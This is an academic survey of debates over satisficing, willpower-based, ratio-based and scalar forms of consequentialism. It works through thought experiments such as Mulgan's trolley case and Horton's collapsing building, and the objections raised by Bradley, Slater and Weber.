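The ranking of outcomes runs smoothly from worst to best, and nothing in it marks the point at which acts become wrong. Chappell accepts that consequentialism by itself gives no reason to draw the line at one point rather than another, a worry that led Slote, and later Norcross, toward the scalar view. The top of the ranking, where maximizers draw the line, is a natural place for it, but so is the bottom. Chappell, following Slote, compares maximizing with a minimalist theory on which an act is wrong only if it is the very worst available, and few people would find that theory attractive just because its cutoff is tidy.

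Satisficers can reply that vague boundaries are common and mostly harmless. Some people are clearly tall and others clearly aren't, though no exact height separates them. Similarly, an outcome worth 95 may clearly be good enough and one worth 10 clearly not, with no definite answer around 80. This is a good reply to anyone who finds it absurd that 80 is right and 79.9 wrong. It also fits Peter Railton's remark, quoted by Chappell, that "wrong" applies clearly only to acts far enough below normal expectations to deserve real criticism.

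But vagueness explains only why the threshold has no exact location, not why it lies around 80 rather than 30. "Tall" means tall for a particular group, such as children or basketball players, and we can measure that group to find roughly where tallness begins. Nobody deserves blame for being short, either. Lawmakers who set the voting age at 18 could have chosen 19, but they can defend their choice by saying that elections need some definite age. A moral philosopher can't use this defense if he thinks that acts below the threshold were wrong before anybody chose a threshold.

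Chappell has a better answer, suggesting that an outcome is good enough when it meets a standard of minimal decency. One way to find that standard is to count an outcome as good enough if the agent's nonmoral reasons, such as her own interests, are strong enough to justify refusing every morally better option. Another is to ask how much concern for others a person must show to avoid blame, and to require the best results she can achieve with that much effort. If there are facts about the weight of reasons or about who deserves blame, they determine the level, so the theorist doesn't have to make up a number.

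These facts come from outside the ranking of outcomes. Suppose two volunteers each have plans worth 100 and 90, counting everyone's welfare, but one would have to miss her sister's wedding for the better plan, while the other has a free weekend. On Chappell's approach, the plan worth 90 might be good enough for the first volunteer but not for the second. Vallentyne's definition of consequentialism rules this out, because the two volunteers face outcomes of the same value. A satisficer can therefore have a principled cutoff, but only by letting something besides the value of outcomes help determine what is right.

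## The objection that satisficing permits pointless harm

No matter how a satisficer chooses the threshold, her theory permits every outcome at or above it, including one that the agent reached by preventing a better one. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, argues that this is enough to refute the view. Suppose the threshold is 20. If a man stays on his couch, things will go well without him and the outcome will be worth 100. If he gets up and interferes, it will be worth only 20. Both outcomes reach the threshold, so the theory permits him to do either.

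These values already include the man's own welfare, and getting up does him no good. His act is gratuitously suboptimal: it brings about a worse outcome when a better one would have required no greater sacrifice from the agent. Raising the threshold to 90 only limits the damage, since he is still permitted to get up and destroy 10 points of value. A threshold of 100 forbids this, but then satisficing requires the same act as maximizing. The other formulas have the same problem. If an outcome within 20 points of the best is good enough, he may destroy 20 points, and if everyone must end up with at least 50, he may lower a neighbor from 150 to 50.

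The theory also gives the wrong verdict on the man if he stays where he is. Satisficers naturally count anything better than good enough as supererogatory. Chappell points out in *Willpower Satisficing* that lazing in a chair could then count as going beyond the call of duty, if doing nothing would produce enough good.

### Doing and allowing

A satisficer might reply that people need not always make things better, but they must not make things worse. Most people do think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help. Bradley answers by comparing two situations. In the first, as before, the man produces 100 by staying on the couch and 20 by getting up. In the second, he produces 100 by getting up and 20 by staying. Satisficers want to let him stay on the couch in the second situation, because their theory is meant to permit such choices. But he chooses between 100 and 20 in both situations,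 and an act-consequentialist looks only at the value of the outcomes. So if 20 is good enough when it results from his staying on the couch, it is also good enough when it results from his interfering.

A satisficer could add a separate rule against causing harm, but the value of outcomes alone would no longer determine which acts are permissible. The rule would also miss some cases, because a choice can lead to a worse outcome without preventing any good. Rogers (2010), in *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism*, credits Earl Conee with the example of someone who picks the less enjoyable of two movies. The pleasure of the better movie was not already going to occur, so he passed it up without preventing it.

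### Mulgan's trolley case

In 2001 Tim Mulgan gave a more violent version of the objection. A trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. Mary is on a bridge above the track with a heavy sandbag, a light sandbag and a bystander named Bob. She knows the outcome of each of her options, and none would require any sacrifice from her.

| Mary's act | Passengers who die | Does Bob die? | Net lives saved, compared with doing nothing |
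|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the heavy sandbag | 0 | No | 10 |
| Shoot Bob, whose body stops the trolley | 0 | Yes | 9 |
| Throw the light sandbag | 2 | No | 8 |
| Throw Bob | 1 | Yes | 8 |

In *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily*, Turri sets out Mulgan's argument as follows. Satisficers allow Mary to throw the light sandbag, because saving eight lives is good enough. If one outcome is good enough, so is any outcome at least as good. Shooting Bob has an outcome at least as good as throwing the light sandbag, so Mary may shoot Bob. But plainly she may not, so satisficing consequentialism is false.

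A satisficer could set the bar high enough to exclude the murder, but it would have to be above nine tenths of the good that the heavy sandbag would secure, because shooting Bob secures that much. Slater's *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* presents this as a dilemma: if the theory seldom lets people fall short of the best, it is hardly less demanding than maximizing, and if it often does, it will permit some acts that nearly everyone finds abhorrent.

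A familiar objection to maximizers also involves murder. A surgeon could secretly kill one person and use the organs to save five patients. Maximizers can answer that killing the one would at least have the best consequences, and that our intuitions mislead us because murders usually turn out terribly. Slater observes that satisficers cannot say this in Bob's case, because by their own ranking Mary had a better option that required no sacrifice from her.

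### Making room for self-sacrifice

Turri denies that saving eight lives is good enough. He holds that an outcome is not good enough if the agent could have achieved a better one without giving up anything that matters appreciably to her. Mary would give up nothing by throwing the heavy sandbag, so on his view she has to throw it. Turri does not think it is too demanding to require people to do better when they would give up nothing important.

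Turri then considers a case in which Mary has a weak spine and throwing the heavy bag would paralyze her. He replies that his condition is only necessary, so it does not imply that she may do anything less, and that it is unclear whether morality requires her to paralyze herself. But even if it is unclear whether she must throw the heavy bag, nobody doubts that she may not shoot Bob. If paralysis is too great a sacrifice to require, shooting him gives the best result she can get without it. Turri's condition therefore rules out throwing the light sandbag, which saves one life fewer, but not the murder.

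Bradley examined a version of satisficing in the spirit of Turri's proposal and another that came out of a conversation with Garrett Cullity. On Cullity's version, an act is right if it maximizes value, or if its outcome reaches the threshold and every better alternative would be worse for the agent.

To see how they differ, suppose that the threshold is 80, and that a man's welfare is 50 and everyone else's combined is 50, for a total of 100. In one situation he can give his savings to famine relief, and in another he can intercept an envelope of money on its way to other people. The column for Turri's condition shows the results of using it as the whole test, although Turri claims less for it.

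| Option | His welfare | Others' welfare | Total | Turri's condition | Cullity's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep his savings | 50 | 50 | 100 | Permissible | Permissible |
| Give them, then dump half the food in a river | 20 | 120 | 140 | Permissible | Wrong |
| Give them and deliver all the food | 20 | 180 | 200 | Permissible | Permissible |
| Let the envelope arrive | 50 | 80 | 130 | Permissible | Permissible |
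| Intercept the envelope | 60 | 50 | 110 | Wrong | Permissible |

Turri's condition requires the donor only to match the 100 he could achieve without a sacrifice, so it permits him to throw away half the food once he has given up his savings. Cullity's version forbids this, because delivering all the food is better and leaves him no worse off.

Cullity's version does permit the man to take the envelope, because the only better option is to let it arrive, which would leave him with 50 instead of 60. Bradley accepts that taking it is not gratuitous, since the man has a selfish reason, but he thinks the theory is wrong to permit it. Rogers calls such an act an inappropriate, rather than gratuitous, prevention of goodness. Cullity's version goes wrong by treating a gain the man forgoes as a sacrifice.

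### Rogers's version

Rogers looks for a version of satisficing that forbids both kinds of act. He first requires that the situation after an act be good enough and no worse than the situation before it. This forbids people from destroying what already exists but still permits them to block improvements. In his example, Smith eats a cookie when leaving it alone would have given him the same pleasure and other people more.

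Rogers then revises Cullity's version so that a better option counts as a sacrifice only if it leaves the agent worse off than before the act. Letting the envelope arrive leaves the man at 50, where he started, so he is not permitted to take it. But under this revision even a small loss would excuse someone from choosing a much better option, so Rogers also requires the loss to be significant compared with what is at stake.

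A further change deals with trivial benefits. Trent is relaxing on a bench and would get slightly more pleasure from a candy bar at a nearby snack stand. He would not lose any welfare by fetching it, so the theory as it stands requires him to get up. Rogers therefore excuses people from making improvements that are not appreciable, and whether an improvement is appreciable depends partly on the exertion it takes. Since the candy bar would add very little and Trent would have to walk over and ask for it, he may stay on the bench.

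*Accommodating Options* (2019) quotes the principle that results. An act is right if it maximizes utility. Any other act must pass all of these tests:

- Its outcome reaches the threshold.
- The situation after the act is at least as good as the situation before it.
- Every better alternative either would leave the agent significantly worse off than before, or would not be appreciably better.

The man on the couch is not permitted to get up, because staying put is much better and requires no sacrifice from him. Mary is not permitted to shoot Bob if using the heavy sandbag would require little or no sacrifice from her.

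The case where Mary has a weak spine is harder, because the result depends on what the second test means by the situation before the act. When she makes her choice, all twelve people are alive and she can still walk. If that is the baseline, every option leaves things worse, including throwing the heavy sandbag, which paralyzes her. Only the best act is then permissible, so she has to throw the heavy sandbag. If the baseline is instead where things were heading, with ten people about to die, shooting Bob is a large improvement. The only better act would paralyze her, so she may kill him as long as the outcome reaches the threshold.

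Mulgan also objected that theories which refer to the agent's own losses are not really consequentialist. Rogers replies that a loss to the agent is itself a result of what she does. That is true, but his theory also gives this result a special role. Two acts with equally good outcomes can differ in permissibility because the agent bears the loss in one case and a stranger bears it in the other. His theory therefore fails the condition that the value of the outcomes must fully determine which acts are permissible.

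### Tucker's answer

Tucker defends satisficing without adding a clause about sacrifice. He takes Bradley's complaint to be that a satisficer has no reason to reject the best option, and he answers that the goodness of the lesser option is such a reason. If a life with 9 million units of well-being is available, those units justify choosing it. A reason that justifies choosing an option also justifies turning down the others, including a life with one more unit.

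The same reason also supports the better life, which may seem odd. Tucker compares this to the case of a crude utilitarian who can give 50 units of well-being to either Joe or Jack. The prospect of 50 more units equally justifies helping either one instead of the other. Tucker concludes that a reason can leave a person free to choose without weighing against any of her options.

Rogers takes the opposite view of Smith's cookie. He says Smith's pleasure was presumably no reason to eat it, since Smith would have had the same pleasure anyway. This seems the better account when other people bear the loss. Otherwise, saving the ten passengers would justify Mary in shooting Bob instead of using the sandbag, even though the sandbag would save the same ten. Tucker also needs Asymmetry, his claim that improvements above the threshold never require anything of us. His statement of it counts an option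 as good enough if the agent herself is well off in it. That may suit someone choosing how good her own life will be, but it doesn't show that being well off entitles her to make others worse off for no benefit.

### Bradley's two conditions

Bradley concludes that satisficing remains worth considering only if its defenders can produce a version that does not permit the gratuitous prevention of goodness, and can show that satisficing is necessary to solve some problem, such as demandingness. Rogers presents his theory as meeting this challenge.

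Rogers's principle only partly meets the requirement about gratuitous prevention. It permits the donor who has given up his savings to dump half the food, because the only better option, delivering all of it, would leave him at 20, which is significantly worse than the 50 he had before. The principle permits this even though he will end up at 20 either way. Cullity's version forbade this waste because it compared the better option with what the agent actually does. Rogers changed the comparison to deal with the envelope, and so permitted the waste again. He could exclude both by allowing an agent to pass over a better option only if it would leave him worse off than he was before and also worse off than the act he chooses would.

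The requirement that satisficing be necessary is harder to meet. Rogers argues that his theory makes morality less demanding and leaves room for supererogatory acts, but that would show only that satisficing is one way to get these results. Suikkanen's *Consequentialist Options* describes a hybrid view that gets them without a threshold. It permits a suboptimal act if the act is not significantly worse than the best one and the best one would require a significant personal sacrifice.

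Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, argues against using any threshold for outcomes, because an outcome's value is often out of proportion to the burden of producing it. People could skip easy acts with wonderful results if the threshold were low, and might have to bear enormous burdens for tiny gains if it were high. Rogers's clause about sacrifice avoids this problem above the threshold but not below it. When no option is good enough, his theory requires maximizing, and *Accommodating Options* notes that a person would then have to die to save someone whose survival was worth one unit more than her own.

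The same paper argues that the theory is too strict about what people do to themselves. Under the theory, someone who tears a muscle by rushing at the gym acts wrongly, not just stupidly, because he makes things worse when he could easily have lifted properly. Someone who would enjoy a vacation in Fiji appreciably more than one in Belgium acts wrongly by going to Belgium. She also acts wrongly if she gives up Fiji to send a friend to Belgium, unless the friend would enjoy Belgium nearly as much as she would enjoy Fiji.

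Suikkanen raises a similar doubt about small losses to others. Ann and her friend Ben are choosing between two television shows and don't mind which they watch. One would give each of them twelve units of pleasure and the other nine. It seems harsh to say that Ann does wrong by picking the second. Rogers could call the difference too small to be appreciable, but he also says that a modest improvement is appreciable if it takes very little effort, and choosing the other show takes none. The couch case is persuasive because 80 points are at stake, and it doesn't follow that doing less good is wrong whenever doing more would take no effort or sacrifice.

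Little of Slote's idea survives in Rogers's theory. Trent may stay on his bench, but Slote's office worker has a weaker excuse because free snacks are within her reach. The warrior who asks only for his family's comfort acts wrongly, because a larger wish would have been far better for them and no harder to make. For Slote, any act that reached the threshold was permissible. In Rogers's theory, reaching it is never enough, and an act that falls short is permissible only if it is the best available. Permission to do less than the best therefore comes from the clauses about sacrifice and appreciable improvement, not from the threshold, and deleting the threshold would only make the theory less demanding. Chappell, who says that Rogers answers Bradley by adding "epicycles," drops the threshold and limits the agent's burden directly. Weber also drops it, but denies that there is an absolute limit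 on the burdens morality can impose.

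## Limiting the burden on the agent instead of the good required

In *Willpower Satisficing*, Chappell limits the effort that morality can require but still asks the agent to do the most good possible within that limit. Under his rule, an act is permissible if and only if it produces at least as much utility as every alternative that requires no more willpower than X or than the act itself, whichever is greater. X is the effort ceiling, the most effort that morality can require of the agent at that moment.

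Suppose the flood volunteer's ceiling is 5 units of effort. Plan A, worth 100, would take 9 units. Plan B, worth 90, would take 4, and plan D, which achieves nothing, would take none. The best she can do for 5 units or less is B, so B is permissible and D is wrong. A is also permissible, since nothing she could do for 9 units or less would be better. It is supererogatory because it takes more effort than morality can demand. A plan worth 95 that also took 9 units would be better than B, but she would not be permitted to choose it, because she could carry out A with the same effort.

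The rule excludes gratuitous suboptimality in the same way, because an act is wrong, however much effort it takes, if the agent had a better option that took no more effort. So the man on the couch may not get up and ruin things, and the donor who has given his savings may not dump half the food in the river. Lazing in a chair is never supererogatory, however much good comes of it, because it takes no effort.

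### Willpower and blame

Chappell measures burdens in willpower, whereas Cullity and Rogers measured them in welfare. He chose willpower partly because of a pair of cases. In the first, a woman could save many lives by donating a certain share of her savings, which she has never seriously considered doing. In the second, she scheduled a transfer of the same sum while sleepwalking and got used to the idea in her dreams, so when she wakes up she only has to leave the transfer in place. She would lose the same amount of money either way, but the second demand is easier to meet, so Chappell concludes that it is less demanding.

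He also points out that some things feel like a burden without making the person worse off. A lazy man may know that he would feel better if he exercised, even during the exercise itself, and still find it hard to start. The relevant effort is in getting himself to the gym rather than in lifting the weights.

Chappell sets the ceiling at the effort a person must be willing to make to show adequate concern for others and so avoid blame. A selfish man's ceiling is high because he has to overcome a lot of selfishness to treat others decently. If he grows kinder and treating them decently takes only a quarter as much willpower, his ceiling falls to a quarter of what it was. If someone has a malicious urge, their ceiling is at least as high as the effort needed to restrain it. Bad people therefore can't use the difficulty of being good as an excuse.

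Many philosophers would say that people deserve blame because they acted wrongly. Chappell thinks blame can instead explain wrongness, partly because there is a sharp difference between blaming someone slightly and not blaming her at all. But he takes the line between adequate and inadequate concern from other theorists, and his ceiling can be only as definite as that line.

Chappell's rule counts only effort, which has some odd results. In one example, Adam has taken a pill that temporarily suppresses his emotions, and he can save either his best friend or five strangers. Letting his friend die would take no great effort now, but once the pill wears off he would be devastated for the rest of his life. Chappell accepts that Adam must save the five. He also accepts that people who could maximize without effort would have to do so.

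Chappell thinks the most serious objection to his rule concerns hobbies. Training for a marathon takes a lot of willpower, and the runner could nearly always have done more good with the same effort, so the rule seems to forbid it. Chappell replies that giving up the marathon may be a first step toward giving up every personal project, which would be very hard to sustain for a lifetime. He calls this reply promising but not decisive, because his rule judges single acts, and an evening at a food bank may take no more willpower than an evening run.

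### Two children under a collapsing building

Slater quotes a case from Joe Horton that shows why the rule has to mention the effort of the act itself. A collapsing building is about to crush two children. A bystander can do nothing, save one child and lose both his arms, or save both children and lose both his arms. That sacrifice is so great that he seems free to do nothing, so his ceiling is zero. If the rule required only as much good as he could do within the ceiling, he would only have to match the result of doing nothing, so he could save one child and leave the other. Under Chappell's further clause, saving only one is wrong, because saving both would take no more effort.

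It follows that he may save both children or neither, but not one. An Oxford blog post, Practical Ethics' *How Morality Might Ask Less of Scrooges and More of Kinder Folks* (2015), defends this kind of result and accepts that a partial rescue can be morally worse than none, though not when those are the only two options. Critics who can't accept this have to deny either that the sacrifice is optional or that doing less good than one could at no extra burden is wrong. Act-consequentialists face a further difficulty, because the rule forbids saving one child but permits saving neither, which has a worse outcome.

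### Slater's objections

Slater objected in 2020 that the efficiency clause is too harsh on generous people. In Weber's version of the case, a donor decides to give away all her savings, which is far more than morality can demand. She can give to a charity that fights hunger or to one that does slightly less good by funding research into an illness her mother, a medical researcher, dreamed of eradicating. If the two gifts take the same effort, she acts wrongly under the clause by choosing her mother's cause. Slater also mentions someone who treats his mother to a meal at his own favorite restaurant, although hers would have made the two of them slightly happier in total.

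Chappell's defenders could say that giving against one's own preference takes a little more willpower, so the two gifts are not equally burdensome and the donor may choose either. But if such small differences count, the rule excuses too much. Weber imagines a man who runs into a burning building, saves two people and leaves a third because he doesn't particularly like that person. If his dislike makes the third rescue even slightly harder, the rule permits him to leave. Ignoring such differences would avoid this result but would be unfair to the donor.

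Some philosophers would accept the harsh verdict on the donor. Another post on Practical Ethics argues that being free to keep $200 doesn't make a person free to give it to a much less effective charity, unless missing out on her favorite cause is a real burden on her. It compares this to choosing between saving one person in West Lake and saving a hundred in East Lake. The comparison is persuasive when one charity does a hundred times as much good, but the donor's two charities are nearly equal. Slater suggests that Chappell's defenders might call the donor's gift a minor wrong that doesn't warrant criticism. Chappell himself can't easily say this, because he ties wrongness to blame.

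Slater (2023) objects that the rule is also too lenient, and gives a recipe for counterexamples. An agent can do nothing, use 5 units of effort to produce 10 units of good, or use 5.1 units of effort to produce 10,000. Suppose the situation requires no effort of her. Doing nothing is then permissible. So is the second option, since nothing she could do with 5 units of effort or less would produce more good. She may therefore forgo 9,990 units of good to save a tenth of a unit of effort. The second option could even be a murder, such as shooting Bob in Mulgan's trolley case, if pulling the trigger were slightly easier than pushing the heavy sandbag.

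Chappell can answer that we would blame anyone who refused to push a sandbag, so the ceiling is high enough to require it. Slater agrees, and therefore turns to rescues so burdensome that nobody would blame the agent for doing nothing. In his variation on Horton's case, the second child has a cold that the rescuer would catch. Saving both children is now very slightly harder than saving one, so the rule again lets the rescuer leave the second child behind. This objection is more serious than the one about charities, because Chappell himself says it is never permissible to do just a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount.

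Slater tries several repairs, one of which treats all acts that take roughly the same effort as equally burdensome. But suppose each £50 saves a child, and a donor finds any gift from £50 to £99 about equally hard and £100 noticeably harder. She would have to give £99 but could stop there, a pound short of saving a second child. If she had to reconsider slightly larger gifts each time she raised her own, the demands could become extreme.

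Another fix requires the agent only to avoid options that do significantly less good than others that take similar effort. If "significantly" means a large fraction of the total, killing Bob becomes permissible when there are a thousand passengers on the trolley. If it means a fixed amount, such as one life, a person who gives generously must keep giving as long as a few more dollars would save someone, while a person who does the bare minimum does nothing wrong.

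### A ratio in place of a ceiling

Weber traces these problems to the ceiling. Chappell requires the best act that falls within it, even if that act is barely better than an easier one, and he requires no sacrifice beyond it, however much is at stake. Weber rejects both claims. In one of his cases, he has a spare bouquet that his elderly neighbor would enjoy a little, but the weather is bad and his chair is comfortable. Taking her the flowers would be better and is hardly a burden, so on Chappell's view he must go. Weber thinks nobody could reasonably blame him for staying in. In the other case, he is stuck on a railway track and can save himself only by blowing up a full train that is speeding toward him. Weber thinks he must let the train hit him, though that is as great a burden as any.

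His alternative is to compare how much more good a harder option would do with how much more burdensome it would be. For a harder option *a* and an easier option *b*, the ratio is

(good of *a* − good of *b*) / (burden of *a* − burden of *b*).

For Weber, an act is permissible if and only if no better option is equally or less burdensome, and no better but more burdensome option has a ratio that reaches a set level. He doesn't specify the level or choose between welfare and willpower as the measure of burdens.

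Suppose the level is 5, and both good and burdens are measured in welfare. A life is worth 100 units, a pair of arms 50, and freedom from a cold 0.1. The neighbor would gain 3 units from the flowers, and the giver would lose 1 from the walk. The explosion would kill 200 passengers. The extra good in the table is net of the agent's own loss.

| Harder option compared with easier one | Extra good | Extra burden | Ratio | Result at level 5 |
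|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the flowers, or stay in | 2 | 1 | 2 | He may stay in |
| Spare the train, or blow it up | 19,900 | 100 | 199 | He must spare it |
| Save both children, or neither | 149.9 | 50.1 | about 3 | He may save neither |
| Save both children, or only one | 99.9 | 0.1 | 999 | He may not save only one |

These are the results Weber wants, and Horton's bystander may still do nothing even when the second child has a cold. The rule also gives the generous donor some freedom. If choosing the hunger charity would do 4 more units of good and burden her by 2 more units, the ratio is 2 and she may support her mother's cause. If the charity would do a hundred times as much good as the research, she is probably not permitted to support the research.

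With Slater's numbers, the ratio of the third option to the second is 9,990 / 0.1 = 99,900, so any level up to that figure rules out the murder. The ratio of the third option to doing nothing is 10,000 / 5.1, or about 1,961. Slater's agent was supposed to be free to do nothing, but Weber's rule permits this only if the level is above 1,961. Weber could reply that she ought to help when 5.1 units of effort would do so much good. Even so, a level that gives the intended results in one case may not do so in another.

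### Scheffler's prerogative

Decades earlier, Scheffler (1982) proposed a rule with the same structure, the "agent-centred prerogative," in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*. Each agent may give their own interests some extra weight. They may choose a worse outcome unless a better one exceeds it by more than that weight times the sacrifice they would have to make to bring the better one about. With a weight of 5, someone who would have to sacrifice 100 units to achieve the best outcome may choose one that is up to 500 units worse.

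Scheffler wanted to protect people's integrity, by which he meant the fit between their values and their actions. Maximizing consequentialism lets people devote energy to their own projects only in proportion to how much those projects matter from an impersonal point of view. He considered giving everyone a "protected zone," such as half their time, in which they could do whatever they liked. He rejected it because it would split each person into a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist, and because it would put no limits on the egoist. The prerogative lets people pursue their projects at any time, unless too much good would be lost.

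Weber agrees that his rule and Scheffler's have the same structure. They disagree more about why people may do less than the best than about when they may. Weber says that Scheffler's reasoning depends on rejecting the utilitarian account of value and requires measuring burdens in terms of welfare. He wants to leave room for a maximizing account of what people have most reason to do, and to relax only the standard for blaming them. He seems to overstate the disagreement about value, since Scheffler also ranks outcomes impersonally and always permits the best one.

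### Where to set the level

Weber answers the objection that a fixed level lets demands accumulate. Suppose each €50 saves a life and the first €50 is worth giving. The next €50 then seems worth giving too, and so on until the donor has nothing left. Ulla Wessels proposed a "bulk discount," which raises the level for people who already carry heavy burdens. Weber considers this unnecessary because each further €50 reduces the donor's welfare more as she gets poorer, which lowers the ratio of good to burden. If burdens are measured in effort, the twenty-first hour of hard work may take more willpower than the first. If it doesn't, he sees no reason to treat it differently.

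This reduces the demands only slightly. At a level of 5, the donor has to keep giving until another €50 would mean losing about a sixth of what a life is worth, and by then she would be destitute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* describes views closer to Wessels's, on which a person's own good counts for more when she has more to lose. She might be allowed to forgo a benefit to others up to five times as great as her own loss to avoid a headache, but one twenty or thirty times as great to keep her legs or her life.

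Weber also considers the worry that any cutoff causes trouble for cases close to it. A tiny change in the ratio between the good and the burden can make an act wrong, but he points out that the same is true under maximizing. He thinks outcome thresholds and effort ceilings go wrong because each tracks only one of the two things that matter, the good or the burden, while the ratio changes when either does.

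But no single level seems to excuse small luxuries while still forbidding terrible acts. Suppose the man who wants new shoes could save a life with his $100, and going without the shoes would lower his welfare by 0.1 units. The ratio is 999, so he may buy them only if the level is higher than that. But at such a level, the person on the track may also blow up a train with 900 people on board, because the ratio there is only 899. Wessels's discount would make matters worse, since dying is a much heavier burden than wearing old shoes. Weber can accept that buying the shoes is wrong, but then his rule is still largely open to the objection that led people to give up maximizing.

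But the formula treats killing people the same as failing to save them. Shelly Kagan objected to Scheffler's prerogative on similar grounds, arguing that it would let people harm others for their own benefit, and Scheffler later modified it in response to Kagan and others. One of Weber's own examples raises the same problem. He and a stranger both need a lifesaving drug, which the stranger has. Weber says that common sense forbids killing the stranger to get it. But one of them will die either way, so if their lives are equally valuable, sparing the stranger does not lead to a better outcome. Neither of Weber's tests therefore rules out the murder.

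Slater had already considered a ratio rule in 2023, as a way to repair Chappell's, and found a different problem with it. In Slater's example, a woman can stop the trolley with either a sandbag or a gun, but she will lose her legs reaching either one. Using the gun means killing Bob, whom she hates so much that going to the sandbag would take vastly more willpower. If that adds 50 units to her burden and Bob's life is worth 100, the ratio of good to burden is 2, and a rule with a level of 5 permits her to shoot him.

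Weber mentions Slater's ratio rule only to point out that it still has an effort ceiling, and he doesn't discuss the woman who hates Bob. He could refuse to count effort that comes from malice, but then he would need something like Chappell's theory of adequate concern. Slater considers instead measuring the effort a typical person would need, since most people don't long to shoot Bob. This would forbid the murder, but it would no longer track how hard the act is for the person who has to do it, which was one reason for counting willpower.

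## Scalar consequentialism and the case for dropping right and wrong

Satisficers ask how much good is enough, while Chappell and Weber ask how great a burden morality can impose. Scalar consequentialists ask neither question, because they deny that moral theory needs a line between permissible and impermissible acts. According to Nojoumian's (2024) *Alastair Norcross, Morality by Degrees*, Norcross has argued for this position since 1988, when he was a graduate student.

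Norcross thinks that, at the fundamental level, morality consists only of reasons for choosing one act over another, and that the strength of each reason depends on how much better the one act is. In the flood example, the volunteer has some reason to choose plan A over plan B, three times as much reason to choose B over C, and six times as much to choose C over D.

Norcross applies this to a doctor who hears of an epidemic in a remote village and could go there to help, at great risk to himself. Going would be the best thing to do. He doesn't claim that the doctor is required to go, or that the doctor would be morally spotless if he stayed home.

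### Deriving a sharp line from a matter of degree

Norcross's first argument has two premises:

1. For a consequentialist, an act is right or wrong because of how much good it produces compared with its alternatives.
2. How much good an act produces is a matter of degree.

Norcross concludes that consequentialists should evaluate acts only in terms that come in degrees. His argument doesn't apply to deontologists, because the properties they care about, such as whether an act breaks a promise, are usually all-or-nothing. He thinks utilitarians made a mistake when they tried to offer a rival list of duties, because they had to turn a continuous scale into all-or-nothing categories.

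Lawlor (2009), in *The Rejection of Scalar Consequentialism*, replies that an all-or-nothing property can be derived from one that comes in degrees without any problem. Sinhababu (2017), in *Scalar consequentialism the right way*, recounts Lawlor's example of a long-jump competition. Winning is all-or-nothing, even though it is determined by distance, which comes in degrees. An athlete who jumps a meter farther than her nearest rival is no more the winner than one who jumps a centimeter farther.

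Kagan adds that maximizers can still rank wrong acts as better or worse. He also doubts that right and wrong are all-or-nothing, since people say that one act is more wrong than another.

These replies defeat the argument as it stands. Norcross grants that being the best available act is not a matter of degree, but he asks why a utilitarian should care whether an act produces the maximum amount of good, or any other particular amount. People have reason to care who wins a long jump, because the winner gets the medal. Norcross therefore needs to show that nothing similar depends on whether an act is the best, or on whether it is good enough.

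### Medals and blame

The second argument is that any line between right and wrong is arbitrary, because nothing in the ranking shows where it should go. Satisficers already face this charge, and Norcross applies it to maximizing too. People care a great deal about who wins a race, even by a fraction of a second, and hardly at all about who comes seventh rather than eighth. But they also give medals to the top three, and they could have honored all three equally. Norcross considers these lines conventional, along with a rule that giving 10 percent of one's income is right and giving 9 percent is wrong.

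Lawlor denies that Norcross can show that every threshold is arbitrary. In his review of *Morality by Degrees*, Chappell uses two principled ways to set a threshold, one based on the agent's own interests and the other on blame, and credits them to Lawlor and Brian McElwee.

In 2006, Norcross treated blame as one more act with consequences. Utilitarians decide whether to punish or blame someone by asking what good it would do. Norcross imagines Agnes, who has always done as much good as she could. Making her a scapegoat might still have slightly better results than leaving her alone. It would be absurd to conclude that she did something wrong, so an act can't be wrong just because punishing the agent would be useful. Likewise, if two people do exactly the same thing, with the same intentions and results, their acts can't differ in wrongness just because punishing only one of them would do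 any good.

Chappell agrees but thinks Norcross has answered the wrong proposal. Whether it is useful to blame Agnes is a separate question from whether she deserves it, just as a belief can be comforting without being reasonable. Elinor Mason made a similar point in a 2025 *Utilitas* symposium on the book. Norcross replied there that he distrusts the gut feelings behind judgments about who deserves blame, because religions, rulers and corporations have influenced them so much. He would instead use consequentialist standards to identify bad traits, such as indifference to suffering, and then ask whether it does good to call the acts that typically come from them "wrong."

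His suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that nobody deserves blame, so a line based on blame need not be arbitrary.

### Equal steps on either side of the line

Even a principled line may not matter. Norcross himself accepts one between good and bad states of the world. Each being gets a positive number if its experience is better than no experience and a negative number if it is worse, and the world is good if the numbers add up to more than zero.

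He then imagines two powerful gods with no moral views. Bart is choosing between a world worth +1 and one worth −1, and Lisa is choosing between a world worth +1 and one worth a billion. Each will flip a coin unless somebody talks them into the better option, and there is time to talk to only one. Talking to Lisa is plainly more important, although only Bart's choice determines whether a world is good or bad.

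Norcross uses the same kind of case to argue against the line between right and wrong. Suppose Smith and Jones have the same income, 1 percent of which is $5,000, and each has a duty to give 10 percent to charity. Smith is wavering between giving 9 and 10 percent, and Jones between 11 and 12. In a second version, the duty is to give $10,000.

| Choice | Extra money for charity | Does it turn a wrong act into a right one? |
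|---|---|---|
| Smith gives 10 percent instead of 9 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Jones gives 12 percent instead of 11 | $5,000 | No |
| Smith gives $10,000 instead of $9,000 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Jones gives $9,000 instead of $7,999 | $1,001 | No |

Norcross says that a utilitarian would put equal effort into persuading the two men in the first version, because either would provide the same amount of help. In the second version she would not think it more important to persuade Smith, although Jones will fall short of his duty whatever he does. The argument runs as follows:

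1. If the difference between right and wrong is significant, a step across the line matters more than an equal step elsewhere, and it should outweigh at least a small difference in goodness.
2. To a utilitarian, a step across the line matters no more than an equal step elsewhere, and it doesn't outweigh even one dollar.
3. So, for a utilitarian, the difference between right and wrong is not significant.

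Lang (2013), in *Should Utilitarianism Be Scalar?*, rejects this argument. Tobia describes Lang's main case in *A Defense of Scalar Utilitarianism*. A persuader called Zeus can either get Jones to give 20 percent while Smith gives nothing, or get each of them to give 10 percent. The total is the same, so Zeus is indifferent, even though the second option contains two right acts and the first only one. But Zeus also doesn't need to consider that Jones would do better to give 20 percent than 10, or that Smith would do better to give 10 percent than nothing. Lang compares him to a portfolio manager who cares only about the total return. If Zeus's indifference showed that right and wrong don't matter, it would also show that better and worse don't matter, and scalar consequentialists would have no moral distinctions left.

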